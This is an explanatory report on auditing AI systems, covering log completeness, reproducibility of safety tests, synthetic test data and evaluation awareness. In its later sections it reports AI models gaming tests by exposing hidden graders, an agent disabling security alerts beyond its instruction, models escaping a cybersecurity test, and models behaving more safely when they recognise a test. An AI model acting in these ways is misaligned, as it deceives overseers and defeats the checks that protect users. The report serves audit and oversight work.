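Two American crashes show how records of an event can go missing before they reach investigators. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car uploaded a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

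In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer, including traces of the upload, and Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden anything. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

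The computer in the wrecked car served as a second record. Tesla had built it but no longer had it. Without it, the plaintiffs could not have shown that the upload had taken place. When a company says "we have no such file", one way for an auditor to test that claim is to look for traces of the file's creation or transfer.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had the data on an October 2023 crash but left part of what happened out of its first report to the federal road safety agency. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran into her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The report omitted the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the day after the crash, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate.

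California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said it had shown regulators the full video. The law firm found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

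Checking the car's log against an outside record of its movements would have missed the omission at Cruise, because it happened later, when someone summarised the log. An auditor therefore has to test completeness again each time someone turns a record into a report. Here that meant comparing the written account of the crash with the video, from first contact to the car's final stop.

### What the rules require

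Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

Article 12 lists the log's minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises them as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could check such a log for completeness against this list. For other high-risk systems, someone must first decide which events matter, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to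 keep a second record of them.

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026) describes this in *Two standards, one architecture* as a deliberate division of labour that avoids writing the same rules twice. The international draft entered its final approval stage in August 2026, and the European one was still under approval at the end of September.

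The European standards bodies wanted the main AI Act standards to be available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A catalogue now lists prEN 18229-1 for publication in May 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must still review the standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply.

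The May 2026 text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". This is broader than the usual meaning in discussions of tamper-evident logs, so an auditor should ask a company that advertises "log integrity" which meaning it intends. The draft also explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was working from logs the system itself generated automatically. A regulator who relied on those logs alone would have the problem Zhao describes. The provider decides how much traceability is appropriate to the system's purpose, though the draft attaches extra requirements to some dangers, such as irreversible harm.

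The 2025 text of the international standard, in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, defines a logging component as part of an AI system or something "linked with" one. A recorder run by another organisation would fit that definition and be a better arrangement, but a log file written by the agent's own harness would also fit.

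## Whether a result can be reproduced

A complete and unaltered log of a safety test shows what happened on one occasion. Anyone who repeats the test will probably get a slightly different result, and the auditor has to decide whether the difference matters. Suppose a company tests its customer-service agent with 1,000 conversations designed to trick it into revealing other customers' data, and reports 41 failures. An auditor can have this figure checked in three ways:

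| Check | What happens | What agreement adds | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat run | The company runs the same code on the same system again | The first score was not a fluke or a typing error | Any fault in the test, which the repeat copies |
| Re-performance | The auditor runs the company's test on a system the auditor has identified | The company ran the test as described and reported it honestly | The questions may be too easy or the grader too lenient |
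| Fresh test | The auditor checks the same claim with other questions or another method | The conclusion does not depend on the company's test | The auditor's test may be weaker than the company's |

Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, partly so that auditors can keep applying them as systems change. But a reproducible result can still mean little. Zhao reran CatchBench, a public benchmark for programs that look for AI agents with more permissions than they need, and reproduced its output byte for byte. On one of its six data sources, a rule that looks only at the order in which permissions appear gets a perfect score. Every run will repeat that score, even though it is an accident of how the dataset was built. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019) points out that a reproducible method can produce findings that are not reproducible.

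Repeating a test unchanged can reproduce an inflated score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a public programming benchmark after blocking the web and hiding the projects' code history, because agents could find answers in both. Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 9.1 points lower than in the standard version, and the older Opus 4.6 scored less than one point lower.

A fresh test is most convincing when the developer has never seen the questions. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

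### Why the same input gives different answers

Randomness in word choice explains only some of the variation between runs. A language model scores every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and at temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring one, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they don't. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight tasks ten times each, at settings meant to remove the randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

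Much of the variation between repeated runs of a model comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of any number. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's scores come from billions of such additions. To save time, a service processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

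A model can give different answers to the same request. Horace He traced this problem to batch size in a September 2025 article on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. One request, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large model with public weights, produced 80 different answers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd. After the Thinking Machines researchers rewrote the key calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

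LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the fix for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In tests of 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the new mode produced one. The new mode was about 34 percent slower on average, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines' version. The new mode also accepts a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, so a test can repeat exactly even above temperature zero. At first it could not guarantee identical answers when more than two processors shared a model.

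*CertiSum* (November 2026) overcomes that limit. Its developers put 32 questions to a small model one at a time, in batches of four, and in batches of four spread across four processors. All 32 answers stayed the same across the three setups. With an older deterministic method, three answers changed in the batches and seven changed when the batches were spread across four processors.

Auditors seldom benefit from these fixes yet because, according to *GYROval* (2026), commercial services still don't guarantee identical answers. A few matching answers don't show that a service is deterministic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five batch arrangements and got the same answer in four, but in a batch of eight the answer changed at the 58th token. An auditor who needs exact repetition should ask the company to run the model in a deterministic mode on a fixed set of machines.

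The same model can get different scores on different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tried 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size at temperature zero. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent. This variation almost disappeared in a number format that keeps more digits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) kept the hardware the same and switched between two common number formats, which changed the answers to between 49 and 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

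Testing at temperature zero makes results more consistent but can hide failures. Suppose that, at the temperature customers use, a model begins a harmful answer to a question 30 percent of the time and a refusal the other 70 percent. At temperature zero it always chooses the more likely opening, the refusal, so the test records no failures however often the auditor repeats it. *GYROval* cites the researcher Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias a score. Testing at the customers' temperature and repeating each question many times is better.

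### Updates, tools and graders

A company can also change a model without changing the model's name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. Someone who repeated the March test in June might have concluded that the March figure was wrong, although both figures were correct when measured.

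Agents' results are harder to reproduce because they also depend on the computing environment. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same programming tasks with different amounts of computing power and memory. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under strict limits, the system shut down any task that used too much memory, even briefly, and 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5 percent without limits. Generous limits also let the agent solve tasks in ways that were otherwise impossible, such as by installing large software packages.

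Anthropic's staff also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, though they had not measured this formally. They recommend scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. When an agent browses the web, a page may also have changed or disappeared since the first test. The test itself may change too. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a programming benchmark, adjusted the time and memory for its tasks, repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy, so a score on it is not a repeat of a score on version 3.0.

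If an AI model grades the answers, the grader adds its own variation. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a model checked 12 conversations for eight kinds of content, making 96 decisions per run. Over ten identical runs, it flagged between 17 and 20 of the 96. All of this variation came from the grader, since the conversations had not changed. An auditor can measure it by grading one set of stored answers several times.

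Individual answers can vary while the overall rate stays steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same task three times and got a success rate close to 96 percent each time, although the number of valid results differed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. To check a claim about a failure rate, the auditor should therefore compare rates and ignore differences in wording.

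### Whether two failure rates agree

The auditor of the customer-service agent runs 500 conversations and finds 30 failures. That is a rate of 6.0 percent, compared with the company's 4.1 percent. To judge the gap of 1.9 points, the auditor needs its *standard error*, which is roughly the size of error that chance usually causes. For a failure rate p measured in n independent runs, the standard error is:

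sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

- For the company, sqrt(0.041 × 0.959 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 points.
- For the auditor, sqrt(0.060 × 0.940 / 500) ≈ 0.0106, or 1.06 points.
- For the gap, sqrt(0.0063² + 0.0106²) ≈ 0.0123, or about 1.2 points.

By the usual convention, two rates disagree if they differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The gap here is about 1.5 standard errors, so the auditor's result does not contradict the company's report. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

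The result also does little to confirm the company's figure. The 95 percent range for the difference runs from −0.5 to 4.3 points, so the true rate in the auditor's runs could be about double that figure. The auditor should publish the range, because saying only "We reproduced the company's result" would give readers too much confidence.

Suppose the true rates really are 4.1 and 6.0 percent. The number of runs needed to tell them apart depends on who does the extra work:

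| Aim | Company's runs | Auditor's runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make an observed gap of 1.9 points count as a disagreement | 1,000 | About 1,030 |
| Have an 80 percent chance of finding a disagreement | 1,000 | About 8,450 |
| Have the same chance, with both sides running more | About 2,080 | About 2,080 |

Doubling the auditor's runs to about 1,030 gives only an even chance of finding the disagreement, since the observed gap is as likely to fall below 1.9 points as above it. For an 80 percent chance, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error has to shrink to 0.68 points. The company's 1,000 runs contribute 0.63 points, so the auditor's runs can add very little. Having the company run more tests under supervision costs much less than having the auditor make up the whole difference.

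The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the auditor's 500 runs were really 100 questions asked five times each, and the 30 failures came from six questions that failed every time. The repeats then added no information about other questions. When questions come in groups of m, the auditor multiplies the standard error by:

sqrt(1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With m = 5 and r = 1, the auditor's standard error grows from 1.06 to about 2.4 points, the same as for 100 separate questions. Groups of reworded questions need the same correction, usually with a lower r.

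Whether a result needs error bars depends on the claim. Asking those same 100 questions again would give exactly 6 percent every time, so the rate on those questions is certain, but there is a lot of uncertainty about the rate on all the tricks a real customer might try. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) proposes statistical models that keep these two rates apart. According to Future Ethics, one of the report's criticisms is that evaluators often calculate error bars by a method that doesn't match the quantity they report. If the auditor used the company's own questions, comparing the results question by question is also better, because it removes the effect of some questions being harder than others.

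A test result is not reliable evidence if the company repeated the test and reported only the best result. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 percent. A single test of 1,000 runs then has about an 11 percent chance of showing 41 failures or fewer. If the company repeats the test ten times and reports the best result, the chance rises to about two in three. The auditor therefore needs to know how many times the company performed the test.

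### What the auditor needs to repeat a test

The most detailed official guidance on what to save comes from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommended that evaluators keep full logs and the details needed to interpret them. Together with the lessons from the experiments above, that gives a minimum package:

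- *The test*: every question, the code and the exact version of each.
- *The system*: the identifiers and hashes in its provenance record, and the name of the service that ran the model.
- *The settings*: prompts, temperature, any seed, reasoning effort, attempts per question, and whether safeguards were on.
- *The surroundings*: tools, saved copies of any web pages, time limits, and both the guaranteed and the maximum memory.
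- *The grader*: its version and instructions, its own logs, and a comparison of its decisions with human ones.
- *The scoring rule*: how crashes, refusals and retries count.
- *The results*: every input and output from every run, including abandoned ones, with labels that separate practice runs from the final test.

An auditor cannot control everything that affects whether a result can be reproduced. *ToolFailBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service offers no way to set a seed, and that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. In such cases the auditor has to rely on repeating the test many times. The International Network also warns that a service may run a degraded version of a model, for instance because of a software fault or compression. It recommends running a small trial first to see whether the scores roughly match published ones. An auditor should not require a match before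 going ahead, because a real mismatch may be what the audit is supposed to find.

The International Network notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, along with internal and external validity.

American guidance is voluntary and mostly still in draft. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for making evaluations reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

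AI 200-2 is broader. NIST introduced the draft in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and invited comments until 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Under the draft, an organisation designs its own assessment in four stages. The resulting "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the process starts from the organisation's objectives and ends with a stage called "synthesize and interrogate", which turns the results into information for decisions.

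The draft also warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", which Zhao cites to support checking a score against a trivial baseline. Zhao has asked NIST to have evaluation records name the exact object evaluated. This seems a modest request, and it matters more for a custom assessment than for a public benchmark, because an outsider can't look up a custom test elsewhere.

### Withdrawn models

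Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer query it. The company may still have the weights (retention rules determine whether it must keep them) and could run the model privately for an auditor. If the original hardware or software is no longer available, individual answers may differ, but the auditor can still compare failure rates. Testing the successor is a poor substitute because its failure rate may be quite different.

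If the company no longer has the weights or refuses to run them, the auditor can still regrade the stored answers from the original test. For example, if the auditor regrades the 1,000 logged conversations and finds 70 clear failures where the company reported 41, the report was wrong, regardless of how the model would behave today. Regrading does not show that the answers came from the named model or that the company kept all of them, so it depends on the provenance and completeness checks in earlier sections.

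Results from an outside tester who had access at the time are valuable for the same reason. If there are none, the auditor should state that nobody outside the company has reproduced the figure. Auditors can also prepare for a model's withdrawal by running their own test while it is in service and keeping the answers. Otherwise a company could retire the model early to avoid an embarrassing retest.

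### Evidence that nobody can repeat

Some evidence is about events that happen only once. An auditor can't rerun the meeting at which managers approved a release, but can compare the minutes with emails from that day and interview the participants separately. For evidence like this, the important questions are when someone wrote the record and whether other records agree with it.

A single incident can also settle a claim about a model. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed that such models can get out of a cybersecurity test. Nobody needs to reproduce the escape, and trying to would be reckless outside a well-contained copy of the setting. One authenticated leak would refute a claim that an agent never reveals customers' data, just as the email without a grant refuted the March claim.

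A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it didn't happen. If an agent reveals data in one conversation out of 10,000, another 500 conversations have only a 5 percent chance of including at least one case. A company that answers a complaint with "we could not reproduce this" may be telling the truth even though the incident happened.

When a result can't be reproduced, the auditor has to be stricter about authentication. An incident report needs the full transcript, the system version and an independent record. Without the transcript, the auditor can't tell whether somebody instructed the model to misbehave.

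The auditor may still be able to repeat part of the incident by loading the transcript up to the step before it and letting the model continue 200 times. If the model does the same thing in six of those runs, the rate from that point is about 3 percent, though this doesn't show how often ordinary conversations reach that point. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that such a replay is valid only on one fixed combination of hardware and software. If the auditor changes the transcript to look for a cause, they should first measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes, and disregard any effect smaller than that variation.

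## When synthetic test data may stand in for real data

The company invented all 1,000 conversations in the customer-service test to trick the agent. An auditor who repeats the test and gets the same failure rate still doesn't learn how often the agent reveals data to real customers. Invented cases like these are *synthetic test data*. They are sometimes the only evidence available, but the auditor needs a reason to think the system responds to them as it does to real ones.

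### Four kinds of synthetic data

| Kind | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial records | A program learns the patterns in 50,000 loan applications and generates 50,000 imaginary applicants | The averages can match while unusual combinations disappear |
| Prompts written by an AI model | A model writes 1,000 requests for malware | The requests may be more alike, and easier to recognise, than a criminal's |
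| Simulated working environments | An agent gets the email, files and payment system of a company that doesn't exist | The agent may notice, or exploit a bug in the simulation |
| Planted faults | A tester adds a forbidden payment to a genuine log to see whether a monitor catches it | The edit may leave a mark that gives it away |

Synthetic data can protect privacy, since real records may contain medical or financial details that the auditor has no right to see. It can also cover events that are too rare to turn up in a modest sample of real conversations. It allows tests that would be dangerous with real material, such as checking whether an agent will delete a hospital's database. It is also useful before a system launches, when there is no data from real users.

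A bug in a simulated environment can affect the test result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model revealed a task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. METR believes the prompts in the testing software can also affect how often a model cheats.

### What the rules allow

New York City has unusually specific rules on when test data may replace real data. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex and race category, then divides each share by the highest one to get an *impact ratio*. If the tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's ratio is 0.8.

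New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines two kinds of data for bias audits. *Historical data* comes from employers' use of the tool to assess people. *Test data* is any other data used in the audit, so it includes real CVs from elsewhere as well as invented ones. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the audit to use historical data unless "insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". If the auditor uses test data, the published summary must explain why and describe how the data was generated and obtained.

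The rule gives three examples. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on test data or on other employers' historical data. An employment agency whose six months of data are not enough may use test data or contribute its data to an audit that pools several employers' records. An employer with three years of statistically significant data may not rely on test data.

In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, DCWP confirms that it has set no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, which leaves these difficult judgments to the auditor. One of the rule's own examples, which uses historical data on 168 applicants whom a tool scored for "culture fit", shows how much discretion this gives the auditor. One category contains four people, three of whom scored above the median, which gives an impact ratio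 of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. The auditor can't leave the category out, because the rule exempts only categories below 2 percent of the data, and four people are 2.4 percent.

The department also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, for example from a name. The ban makes some sense, because a wrong guess puts a real person in the wrong category. But an employer that never asked applicants for this information may therefore have to use test data. This is an odd result, because the auditor may assign a race to an imaginary applicant but may not guess a real applicant's, even though the imaginary applicant's CV may not resemble any the employer receives.

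The EU's AI Act reverses New York's order of preference when the real data is sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. One condition is that this work "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The exception was previously in Article 10(5), and van Bekkum analysed that version in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025).

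A New York employer has to explain why real data was insufficient, while a European provider that uses sensitive records has to explain why synthetic data was insufficient. The provider could best do this by showing that synthetic records miss a bias that real ones reveal, but it may need the sensitive records to make that comparison. Article 10 also requires test data, real or synthetic, to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

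Singapore has tried to learn from practice before writing binding rules. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a government-owned nonprofit, and its parent agency launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired organisations that already used generative AI with specialist testing firms to help codify good practice (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). The pilot included 16 testing firms and 17 deployers in ten industries (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*).

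AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists "Don't expect test data to be fit for purpose" among its lessons. It also has guest articles on inventing data for adversarial tests and on what AI testers can learn from self-driving car simulations. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the organisers also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The pilot led to a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for businesses.

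### What the auditor should check

None of these rules specifies how good synthetic data has to be. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent offers its 1,000 invented conversations as evidence. The auditor should first ask how the company made them: which model or program wrote them, from what instructions, how many the company discarded, and who decided what counted as a failure. If the company generated 5,000 conversations and kept the 1,000 that the agent handled best, the auditor can't use the resulting failure rate to judge how often the agent fails.

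The labels need the same scrutiny as the cases. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tag every record with its source and labelling process. For one of the benchmark's six sources, they label an agent's permission unnecessary if the agent didn't use it in a recorded run. They acknowledge this is only a proxy, since the agent might need the permission next time.

Even a small sample of real data is useful for comparison. The auditor could mix 200 real conversations with 200 invented ones and ask readers to tell them apart. If the readers are right 90 percent of the time, the auditor should find out how they could tell. Better spelling in the invented conversations may not matter, but it does matter if every invented user who tries to steal data asks for another customer's data in the first message. A more direct check is to run the agent on both sets and compare the failure rates,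 allowing for error bars.

An auditor should check that synthetic data matches the real data in how often features occur together, as well as in how often each one occurs. Suppose 10 percent of a bank's loan applicants are over 65, 10 percent have no credit history, and 6 percent fit both descriptions. A program that reproduces the two 10 percent rates but treats the features as unrelated will give both to only 1 percent of its synthetic applicants. The test will then include only a sixth as many of these applicants as it should, and the bank's system may perform worst on them.

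Synthetic data doesn't have to contain each kind of case in its real proportion, provided the auditor knows that proportion. Suppose 500 of the invented conversations are plain requests for another customer's address and 500 come from someone posing as an employee. The agent fails in five of the plain requests and 36 of the impersonations, which gives the 41 failures the company reported. If 95 percent of real attempts are plain requests, the expected failure rate is:

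0.95 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 7.2% ≈ 1.3%

If 80 percent are impersonations, it is about 6.0 percent. Both figures assume that synthetic impersonators are as persuasive as real ones. Only real logs can supply the real proportions, so synthetic data is much better for showing whether an agent can fail than for estimating how often it does.

This correction allows a test to include many more rare cases than ordinary traffic would. To check for missing cases, the auditor needs a list that didn't come from whoever generated the test, such as past incidents, customer complaints or known attacks. Even a good list will miss some failures, including ones that few test writers would think of. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes one at OpenAI, where a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security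 alerts.

The auditor also has to rule out that the test questions leaked into the training data, because a model that has seen them may only be recalling the answers. Synthetic data helps because the auditor can generate new questions after training has finished, but even new questions can leak if they come from the same source as the training data. If a company trained its malware filter on 100,000 requests written by one model and tests it on another 1,000 from the same model, the filter may block them because it has learned that model's phrasing. The auditor should also try requests from a different writer to see whether the filter still blocks them.

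### One score for six sources

A high score on synthetic data may also mean the test was easy. The simplest check is to run the same test on a *trivial baseline*, a program that follows a rule too crude to be useful. CatchBench shows why the auditor needs to make this comparison separately for each data source.

The benchmark scores programs by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision P, the share of flagged permissions that really are unnecessary, with recall R, the share of unnecessary permissions that the program flags:

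F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that flags every permission has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of permissions that are unnecessary. If that share is s, the program's F1 score is 2s / (1 + s). When Zhao reran the benchmark, this program scored 0.763 on the synthetic source, which implies that about 62 percent of the permissions there were unnecessary. It scored 0.154 on configurations from n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which implies that about 8 percent were unnecessary.

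The table compares this baseline with a combination of five rules that cite guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation.

| Source | How it got its labels | Flag everything | Combined rule | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| synthetic | The builders added unnecessary permissions | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.079 |
| injecagent | The builders relabelled tool lists from an attack benchmark | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.211 |
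| mcp | Two AI models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| sweagent | The agent left the permission unused in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| crewai | Two AI models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.060 |
| n8n | Two AI models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.257 |
| All six pooled | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.053 |

The combined rule scores 0.842 on the synthetic source and 0.411 on n8n, but it improves on the baseline by only 0.08 on the synthetic source, compared with 0.26 on n8n. The pooled score of 0.654 is misleading because a few large configurations from the mcp source dominate it. It also doesn't show the low score on n8n or the two sources where the combined rule does slightly worse than flagging everything.

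The gain on InjecAgent isn't good evidence either. It is the source where order alone gives a perfect score, because the program that assembled the data always listed the tool the user needed first, then the attacker's tools.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an AI model as the judge. It scored 0.990 on injecagent and 0.972 on the synthetic source, but only 0.362 to 0.744 on the three sources labelled by other models. They conclude that scores on injecagent and the synthetic source mainly reflect how the data was built, and that only crewai and n8n provide evidence about the methods. But the two labelling models agreed least on crewai and n8n. The auditor therefore has to choose between invented cases with known answers and realistic cases with doubtful labels, and would do best to have people label some of the realistic cases.

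Sometimes one trivial baseline isn't enough. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests programs that decide whether an agent's records contain enough evidence, and the records are sufficient in only eight of its 64 cases. A program that always answers "sufficient" wrongly approves 87.5 percent of the cases. One that always answers "insufficient" never wrongly approves a case, but it rejects all eight sufficient ones. A company that reports a low rate of wrongful approvals should therefore report wrongful rejections too. The benchmark also compared its own candidate method with simpler checkers, and two of them matched its verdicts on whole cases.

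### Faults planted on purpose

A company may claim that its monitor caught 95 percent of the faults its staff planted in an agent's logs. Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for accepting that kind of evidence:

- The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- No program can find it easily just by looking for traces of the editing.
- The altered and unaltered runs are otherwise alike.
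- The label doesn't depend on any of the detectors under test.
- People have confirmed that it is a real fault.

Zhao and colleagues' own planted faults did not meet all five conditions. They altered records of real agent runs, for example to make a step rely on an outdated version of a file. In the first version, the edit broke a pattern that every unaltered run followed, so a program that looked only for the break found every fault. A second version avoided this break by changing a value and rebuilding the links between steps. But only 6 of the 660 runs had anywhere to plant an outdated value, and it remained unclear whether the faults met the first three conditions. People had not yet confirmed the faults in either version. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the results no weight as evidence, which is a good example for companies that are less strict with their own tests.

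### When related models write, take and grade a test

Suppose one of a company's models writes harmful requests, a second answers them and a third grades the answers. If none of the models recognises a request for malware disguised as a question about backups, the first won't write any such requests, the second would answer any it received, and the third would mark the answers harmless. The test would show no failures of this kind, however many requests it contained.

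The labels can create the same problem. For 661 of CatchBench's 1,187 configurations, a permission counts as unnecessary only if two models both flagged it. If either model took the test, it would find every permission labeled unnecessary, because its own flags helped determine the labels. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a third model as the judge. On the 1,182 configurations that both the judge and the combined rule assessed, the judge scored 0.695 and the rule 0.648. That is a fairer comparison, but Zhao and colleagues warn that models from different developers may agree because they share preferences.

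An auditor can estimate a model grader's error by having people grade a random sample of the answers it graded. Suppose a model finds 40 failures in 1,000 answers and passes the other 960. People check 100 of those 960, chosen at random, and find five failures. The model probably missed about 48 failures (960 × 0.05), so if the 40 it found were real, the failure rate is nearer 8.8 percent than 4. The Singapore report likewise recommends using models as judges "with skill and caution".

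### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test, which becomes a problem for the auditor when the model then behaves differently. Testers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be an evaluation". In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (November 2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that such awareness had risen from 1–2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in some experimental models, and described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Removing the models' awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made that behaviour rarer, so a recognisable test can make a model look safer than it is.

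These measurements cover only what a model writes down. Forkast reported that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model mentioned in 16 percent of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have detected fewer tests, or it may have detected as many and mentioned fewer of them.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warned in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Real use made up for some of the weakness in these synthetic tests, as METR would have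 been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across something like a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

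Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference. The success rate rose substantially when they named the right objective and fell when they named a wrong one. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92 percent of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18 percent of the time when told that the same test was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A plausible explanation is that the model mistook genuine warnings for an attacker's tricks and ignored them.

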